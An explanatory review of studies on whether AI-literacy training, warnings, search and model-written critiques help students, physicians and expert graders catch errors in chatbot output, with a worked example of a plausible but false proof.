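Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text that took about four minutes to read. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to two groups. The control group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group read the same introduction and then an explanation of how the program predicts text, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes.

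All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a solution by GPT-4o, and half of the solutions were wrong. The researchers told them the study was about motivation so that nobody would go looking for errors. For each puzzle, the pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and AI-literacy text |
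|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (catch rate) | 44% | 51% |
| Correct solutions rejected (false-alarm rate) | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The rise in the catch rate was not statistically significant, but the rise in false alarms was (p = 0.025). The pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limitations therefore did slightly worse overall, accepting or rejecting correctly 57% of the time, compared with 62% in the control group.

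The last two rows of the table are rough estimates calculated from the published averages. If the text had only made the pupils readier to call a solution wrong, a false-alarm rate of 37% should have come with a catch rate of about 65%. The actual catch rate was 51%, so the pupils may also have become worse at telling good solutions from bad ones, though with 36 pupils that could easily be chance.

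Pupils could reject a wrong solution without finding the mistake. In one puzzle, two people are each wrong about how fast or slow their clocks are. The error in ChatGPT's solution was in the first step, which had a clock showing 11:55 when its owner, who believes it is five minutes fast, thinks it is noon. Half of the pupils rejected this solution, but only one of those 18 then chose the correct answer. Across the four wrong solutions, pupils who rejected ChatGPT's answer went on to solve the puzzle 22 times out of 69, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

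The false alarms also have more than one possible explanation. A pupil who wanted to solve a puzzle herself had to decline ChatGPT's answer, which then disappeared from the options, so she could not choose it even if she later worked out that it was correct. This applied to both groups, but a text about using ChatGPT wisely may have made more pupils want to do their own work. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions (a correlation of −0.41) but also rejected more correct ones (0.35).

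Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which people who read a five-minute text accepted less wrong advice and rejected less correct advice. According to their summary, reminders to verify the AI's answers had both effects in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in much of the earlier research. Their pupils may also have known the main message already, since those who read the longer text did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group.

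Knowing that AI makes mistakes may lower people's trust in it without improving how well they check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which a lesson about AI as a source of information reduced people's general trust in it, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions also reduced trust, especially among people who knew less about AI. It did not make participants as a whole more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though those who already scored high on a test of AI literacy did gain confidence. This suggests that such information is most useful to people who already know more about AI.

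### Running into the errors during practice

The idea of training people on a machine's failures predates chatbots. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied people who supervised a simulated industrial process with a decision aid, and tested training that exposed them to rare failures of the aid. The researchers hoped that people who had seen the aid fail would keep checking it.

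In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing a fault, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced a miss relied less blindly on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

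The trainees seem to have learned only about the type of failure they had met, though with 24 people the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. If the pattern holds for chatbots, a course whose examples all involve invented references may teach people to check references but leave them just as likely to trust a wrong calculation. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The trainees made fewer omission errors, which suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for that kind of mistake.

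Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils first learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and discussed common problems in models' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt (the instruction a user types into the chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked further questions.

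Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were weak because they left out information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer. Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were weak. A control group solved the same problems without having attended the workshop.

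| | Workshop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

There was little sign of over-correction, since the two groups did not differ significantly on good prompts. But the evidence that the workshop made pupils more discerning is weaker than the first row suggests. Clerc and colleagues calculated how well each pupil separated weak prompts from good ones (d′), and the average was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15), though six prompts per pupil give a noisy score.

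The clearest gain was in follow-up questions. In the workshop group, but not the control group, pupils who asked them after accepting a weak prompt wrote better answers, by about 5 points out of 20. The trained pupils may have asked better questions, but the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not check.

The task closest to error detection was judging whether an answer was correct. Both groups judged answers to good prompts more accurately than answers to weak ones, and this gap, measured as an odds ratio, was about 2.5 times as large among trained pupils. Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign that the workshop made pupils' judgements more accurate. But the analysis covered only prompts that pupils had accepted, and trained pupils had rejected more of the weak ones, so the two groups may have judged somewhat different sets of answers.

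The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may also have been better at science from the start. Of the 162 pupils who began, 116 remained in the analysis, with 76 in the workshop group and 40 in the control group. Another 27 had attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling, and 19 did not finish all six problems. The absences from the workshop group could bias the comparison if those pupils were less motivated. The two-day gap was also too short to show whether the new habits lasted.

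The pupils' ratings of how well they understood and used AI were unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.01). Many evaluations of AI-literacy courses rely on such ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who had played the role of a language model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in an untrained control group. But the experiment was about resisting persuasion, and a higher self-rating is no evidence that people would notice a false statement. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, also used random assignment, to test short lessons for ChatGPT users. Its main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT a health question, not how they judged the answer.

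### Trained doctors and planted errors

Much longer courses exist for professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

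Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

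The errors affected only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. This estimate assumes that physicians in both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice. They may not have, since a doctor who noticed one planted error might have started to doubt the rest of the advice.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help from the error-free advice rather than harm from the errors. A physician who ignored ChatGPT on a hard case would not have been misled, but would still have scored lower than one who could read the right diagnosis.

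*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison with people who saw no explanation, though its participants were 111 novice medical students who received no training. Students who saw misleading AI explanations made significantly less accurate diagnoses than students who saw none. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

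Other studies of trained doctors and students also lack an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial in which all 60 physicians were trained. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Students in both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than the remaining students did, so even after the lecture they did not seem to notice whether its influence was good or bad.

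### Warnings about the answer on the screen

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning in a randomised trial in medical education and concluded that it does not work. One likely reason is that the same warning appears under every answer, so it gives the reader no grounds for checking one answer more closely than another. At best, it can make her more inclined to check all of them.

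A warning that varies from answer to answer could do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians again assessed six cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

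Three language models from different families rated confidence in each recommendation, and the physicians saw the average. Under the trial's plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 85% would be red and an average of 95% would be orange.

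Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score averages the flawed and the sound recommendations, so it doesn't show whether physicians resisted more of the planted errors, accepted more of the good advice, or both. The red or orange lights could also have led some physicians to reject sound advice, with a larger gain on the flawed cases making up for the loss.

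The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together. The light probably accounted for most of the effect. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a high benchmark score would have encouraged physicians to trust ChatGPT too much in this test.

This kind of warning probably works better on planted errors than on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and other models that can give the usual diagnosis should easily detect the change. A mistake that ChatGPT makes itself may come from a gap or error that other models share. All three could then rate the wrong answer highly, and the resulting green light might do more harm than no light.

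Physicians do follow such signals even when they are misleading. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to the same cases with and without a language model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. If the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice much more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). The citation mostly made them more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. A course could teach physicians to open the citation and read it, which takes longer than glancing at a coloured light but does not depend on another model's opinion.

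Another approach adapts the message to the reader rather than to the answer. In the last experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model assistant gave reasons for its recommendation when the user's trust in it was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. Among users with low trust, the share who did not follow good advice fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Among those with high trust, the share who followed bad advice fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. This approach addresses over-correction directly because it gives sceptical users reasons to accept an answer, whereas a standard disclaimer would give them another reason to doubt it. But the assistant has to know how much each user trusts it at that moment, and users with high trust still often followed bad advice.

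## Expert graders and plausible but wrong reasoning

A warning beside an answer tells a physician to be careful, but she still has to find the mistake herself. Mistakes are hardest to find when an argument sounds competent and contains only one false step. Universities, hospitals and AI companies give this work to experts, who know enough to follow every line. But checking a line is harder than following it, and an expert can miss an error that she would recognise at once if someone pointed it out.

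### A short proof with a false step

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether a whole number n must be divisible by 12 whenever n² is. The chatbot says yes and offers a proof (invented for this example):

1. 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, so any number divisible by both 3 and 4 is divisible by 12.
2. Since n² is divisible by 12, it is divisible by 3. Because 3 is prime, n is divisible by 3 too.
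3. In the same way, n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4.
4. So n is divisible by both 3 and 4, and therefore by 12.

The conclusion is false. If n is 6, then n² is 36, which is divisible by 12, but 6 is not. The error is in line 3. A prime number that divides n² must also divide n, which is why line 2 works, but 4 is not prime. 4 divides 36 because each of the two sixes has one factor of 2, so n² being divisible by 4 shows only that n is even.

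A grader can read all four lines and accept each one. Line 3 has the same form as line 2, and "in the same way" suggests that the same reason applies again. If she tests the claim on a number, she may well try 12 or 24, where it holds. She will find the error if she tries to derive line 3 herself. More mathematics would not help her, because she already knows what a prime number is. A reminder that chatbots make mistakes would help only if it got her to try the derivation.

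Experts in other fields also need information from outside the text. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record that attributed a decision to increase diabetes medication to "worsening control". A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not been done yet. Doctors often raise a dose when blood sugar gets worse, so the summary's explanation was what a clinician would expect to read. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support that claim.

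Evaluators may also check less as the work gets harder. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people judge several chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also failed to clearly separate correctness from other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, so task density may not be the only cause.

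### What experts catch without special training

Dong and colleagues measured directly how often experts catch errors by planting wrong scores in the output of EduPanel, their AI judge of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors, with a 10% false alarm rate. An error counted as caught if the expert rated her agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5, so an unsure expert who chose 3 counted as missing it. The experts caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, but only 26 scores were planted.

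The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI gave a planted false score and 17% where its score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own. This is less worrying than it sounds because the experts had scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, and someone who gave a 4 and then sees a false 2 should keep the 4. Of the revisions experts made on planted items, 17% moved towards the false score. But a university that collected only the final scores would not learn that an expert had objected to the AI's judgement.

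The 44% is a poor estimate of how many flawed arguments experts would catch. These experts already had a score of their own and could notice when the AI's score was far from it, while someone grading a proof usually hasn't written one first. On the other hand, scoring a video is partly a matter of taste, and the experts may have accepted some planted scores as defensible opinions.

Reviewers also missed many errors in code, even though code has right and wrong answers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks, some of which contained bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per answer. Even so, they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either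 ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model the researchers had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were typical of those who helped to train ChatGPT.

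Catch rates are harder to find for experts who check AI-written proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts with mathematical training reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected 3. These numbers measure how reliable the judge's flags were, because the experts were given an analysis of each alleged error and did not have to find it themselves. They also checked 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had accepted as valid but different from the human proof. That sample is small. If one in twenty of the 371 had contained an error, 18 random proofs would have included no faulty ones about 40% of the time.

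*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any of the main results. However, the assessments differed in depth, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the results on which the proofs depend. Nobody knows how many errors the proofs contain, so the reviewers could have caught all of them or missed several. This matters because models often make such errors. In *IMProofBench* (2025), the mathematicians who wrote the questions also marked the answers, and they found logical errors in 40% of the responses by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

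Lawyers' failures are more visible because they end up in court records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Some of these filings came from people representing themselves. The count also leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing, so it can't show what share lawyers catch.

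Experts may catch more when they have to score the law separately from the writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on language models that took the exam for membership of the Polish National Board of Appeal. At first, the models' judgments seemed legally valid even to the expert jury. But every model received zero points for its use of legal provisions, because the judgments cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. The jury's job was to examine the texts closely, though, and a busy lawyer would read them less carefully.

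*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably among the easiest errors to catch, because they often make no sense in the sentence and the clinician may remember what she said. A false reason for a higher dose is probably harder to notice because it makes sense when read. The physician trials with flawed ChatGPT advice came closer to testing this, but they scored the physicians' diagnoses, not how many planted errors each physician noticed.

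### Four formats for graders of reasoning

People who train graders of mathematics, code or professional exams often use one of four formats, or a mixture of them.

| Format | What the grader does | Which failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration rounds | Marks answers that experts have already marked, then compares | Graders with different standards or thresholds |
| Worked wrong solutions | Studies convincing solutions with a known error, ideally after looking for it | Accepting a false step because it resembles a valid one |
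| Marking every step | Judges each line separately | Skimming, and trusting a correct final answer |
| Reference solution | Compares the answer with a correct one | Not knowing, or not working out, what is right |

No study in this section tested whether experts trained with one of these formats catch more errors than untrained experts. The evidence for each format therefore comes from how graders have used it and from related experiments. The trials with crowd workers do not answer the question either, because those workers often lacked knowledge that experts already have.

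#### Calibration rounds

PRM800K is the best documented example of several of these formats. It contains about 800,000 judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions written by a language model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected the judgements to train a process reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution.

Before the second phase, which produced about 95% of the data, every labeller had to mark 30 test questions that the researchers had already marked. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. In each later round, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test questions into the ordinary work in no fixed order. They dismissed labellers whose quality fell too far and used the results to make teaching material on common mistakes.

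This procedure mixes selection with training, as the quiz in the Cicero experiments did. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to withhold the material from half of the labellers, but they had no reason to, since they wanted to collect reliable data, not study training.

Labellers can also meet a required level of agreement and still miss errors. Suppose agreement is counted step by step and four of every five steps are sound. Someone who approves every step then agrees with the answer key 80% of the time and passes a 75% threshold without catching a single error. Lightman and colleagues marked in advance which steps a labeller could reasonably call wrong, so their test was probably stricter than this. A manager who copies the 75% rule should measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

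Calibration resembles the frame-of-reference training that employers give managers. Calibration should help most when graders see the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters. It would do little for a grader who misses the flaw in line 3 of the divisibility proof, unless the practice answers contain similar errors and someone explains them.

#### Worked wrong solutions

Trainers who want plausible but wrong solutions can borrow a method from the second phase of PRM800K, outlined in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). The researchers had a model write several solutions to each problem, ranked them with the latest version of the process reward model, and gave labellers the most convincing wrong ones. Random solutions would have included many obviously bad ones, from which labellers would have learned little.

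The researchers did this to get more useful data per judgement, and they did not test whether it made the labellers better at finding errors. The solutions were convincing to a model, but might not be to a mathematician. A practice set also needs sound solutions, because graders who see only wrong ones learn to expect an error every time and will probably raise more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explain each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, although the researchers did not enforce it strictly. The task might be good practice for graders, because they would have to think about what makes a mistake look right. However, the study measured how well the resulting data trained the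 AI critics, so it doesn't show whether the contractors became better reviewers.

#### Marking every step

PRM800K's labellers had to judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. Their instructions reserved the best rating for steps that were correct and that a labeller could verify within about 30 seconds, with a calculator if necessary. In the divisibility proof, a grader would have to label line 3 separately, so three good lines could not make up for a bad one. But she may give it no more thought than she would when grading the whole proof. The medical reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's study also went section by section and still missed many errors.

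A clearer weakness of step marking is that a missing premise has no line for the grader to mark. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and language models both found missing premises harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts in chains of reasoning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found something similar for models. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were pieces of information he had deleted.

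*Critical or Compliant?* tested three instructions and found that naming the type of error helped models find missing premises. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Instruction to the model | Missing premises caught | Sound reasoning flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| With a list of error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Aimed at missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

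The list of error types helped the models catch more errors without extra false alarms. The instruction that targeted missing premises helped them catch still more, but it also led them to flag half of the sound reasoning, and they became worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Experts may respond differently from models, but the results suggest an inexpensive trial in which only half of the graders would be told to ask of each step what it assumes and whether an earlier step established it.

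#### Reference solutions

A grader who has a correct solution doesn't have to work out the answer herself. If she knew that n must be divisible by 6 but not necessarily by 12, she would reject the chatbot's proof in seconds.

This works because the proof ends in a false conclusion. Suppose the student had asked the chatbot to show that n is divisible by 6 whenever n² is divisible by 12, which is true. The chatbot could give the same four lines and add that a number divisible by 12 is also divisible by 6. Its conclusion would match the reference, but line 3 would still be false. A grader who compares only the endings would pass the proof. She has to compare the steps, but two correct proofs can have quite different steps.

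Comparing a proof's steps with those of a reference proof can cause false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, all three of the AI judge's false alarms came from comparing the AI's proofs with a published human proof by Heath. Heath's proof covered a case involving a cube that the AI's proofs left out, and the judge treated the omission as an error, although the statement being proved did not require that case. A tired human grader could make the same mistake, and so could a teaching assistant who knows only the method in the answer key.

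In a related test, McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing several critiques of the same code agreed with one another more if they could also see a description of a known bug. But raters who see such a description already know what is wrong, whereas raters given a reference solution still have to find the difference. And the researchers measured how well raters agreed on the critiques, not how many bugs they would have found alone.

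### When graders agree and are still wrong

Agreement among graders often rises in studies, but that doesn't necessarily mean their accuracy has risen too. All 12 experts in Dong and colleagues' study, for instance, missed the same mistake about DNA copying.

After the experts saw the AI's scores and reasons, their agreement rose from an α of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues regard this as independent evidence that the AI helped the experts judge more consistently. It probably did, but all 12 had just seen the same scores, so if each had moved a little towards the AI, their agreement would have risen whether the AI was right or wrong.

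The drop in the experts' average error is better evidence, though it is smaller under a stricter test. The researcher who set the correct scores had already read the AI's comments, which could favour experts who had moved towards the AI's judgement. The error fell by 0.14 points against those scores, and by 0.05 to 0.10 against references based only on the experts' own blind scores.

Low agreement among graders can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which expert evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of each hallucination and how dangerous it was. They could all have noticed the same false statement but disagreed about whether to call it incorrect, incomplete or unsafe. A calibration round might raise their agreement without helping them catch more errors.

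### Help while judging

Besides training graders, we can give them help while they check an answer. The simplest kind is a web search. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 560 American adults who were not experts. Each participant read nine answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 had written to general questions, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 5. Three of the answers were correct, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one.

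A third of the participants saw only the answers. Another third also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. The rest had to run a search themselves.

| | Correct answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of correct answers unchanged or slightly higher, so participants had not simply become more suspicious. The gap between the ratings of correct answers and minor falsehoods was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. These figures come from average ratings, so they don't show how often participants caught an error. Even with help, participants rated the minor falsehoods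 at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale.

Participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking gave lower ratings to major falsehoods than other participants did, but rated minor ones about the same. They were also more confident in their ratings overall.

About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, so participants often only had to compare the AI's answer with them. A lawyer can check a citation in much the same way, by opening the case. But a grader can't use a search to find out whether a step in a new proof is valid. The experiment also can't show whether searching would help specialists, who may already know what they would find. Companies also have a reason not to offer this kind of help, since participants who saw or ran searches rated the AI lower overall (about 3.3, compared with 3.55), probably because they noticed more of its mistakes.

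Model-written critiques can address the reasoning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who received critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws in short summaries of a passage. When someone had written the summary to mislead, people with critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often. These figures don't measure false alarms, which are also likely to increase as people raise more objections.

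McAleese and colleagues compared contractors who wrote critiques alone with contractors who started from a critique by CriticGPT and could keep, edit or delete its comments. The assisted contractors wrote substantially more complete critiques. They also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those who worked alone, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

The contractors often deleted comments from CriticGPT's critiques but seldom added any, and the critiques they produced were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. So they mostly filtered out false alarms, and when CriticGPT missed a bug, they probably missed it too.

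The amount of filtering needed depends on how the critic is set up. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose among them by estimated quality plus a bonus for the number of problems listed. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. The bonus works much like a grader's threshold, and the researchers say they don't know which setting is best for people who use the critiques.

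In the same paper, the researchers had CriticGPT critique answers of all kinds, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours the critiques somewhat, because it counts only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In about three quarters of those cases, the contractors did not accept the complaint as serious.

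Newer models still raise false alarms. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were right. For every 100 planted errors, a lawyer would receive about 84 correct warnings and 120 mistaken ones. She can dismiss a mistaken warning that a case does not exist by looking it up, but a mistaken warning that a real case does not support the claim takes longer to dismiss because she has to read the case.

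Checking a warning should still be easier than finding an error unaided. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI, and confirmed 263 of them. The papers' authors and readers had presumably missed many of these. But the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted as a test, so an expert who checks only its warnings will miss many mistakes.

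The self-taught training package in the BMJ trial at first raised the number of major errors found by about 47%, similar to the gain of about 50% from model-written critiques. The comparison is loose, because the people, texts and errors were different and neither figure accounts for false alarms. The benefit of a critique doesn't fade as the trained reviewers' advantage did, but a critique can only help with the answer it describes, and its value depends on a model that may have the same gaps as the one that wrote the answer.

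Combining training with critiques would make sense, since contractors who mostly filter critiques need to tell real flaws from invented ones. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues trained people to do that. They also did not retest participants without the help, so their experiments cannot show whether working with search results or critiques made people better at finding errors on their own.
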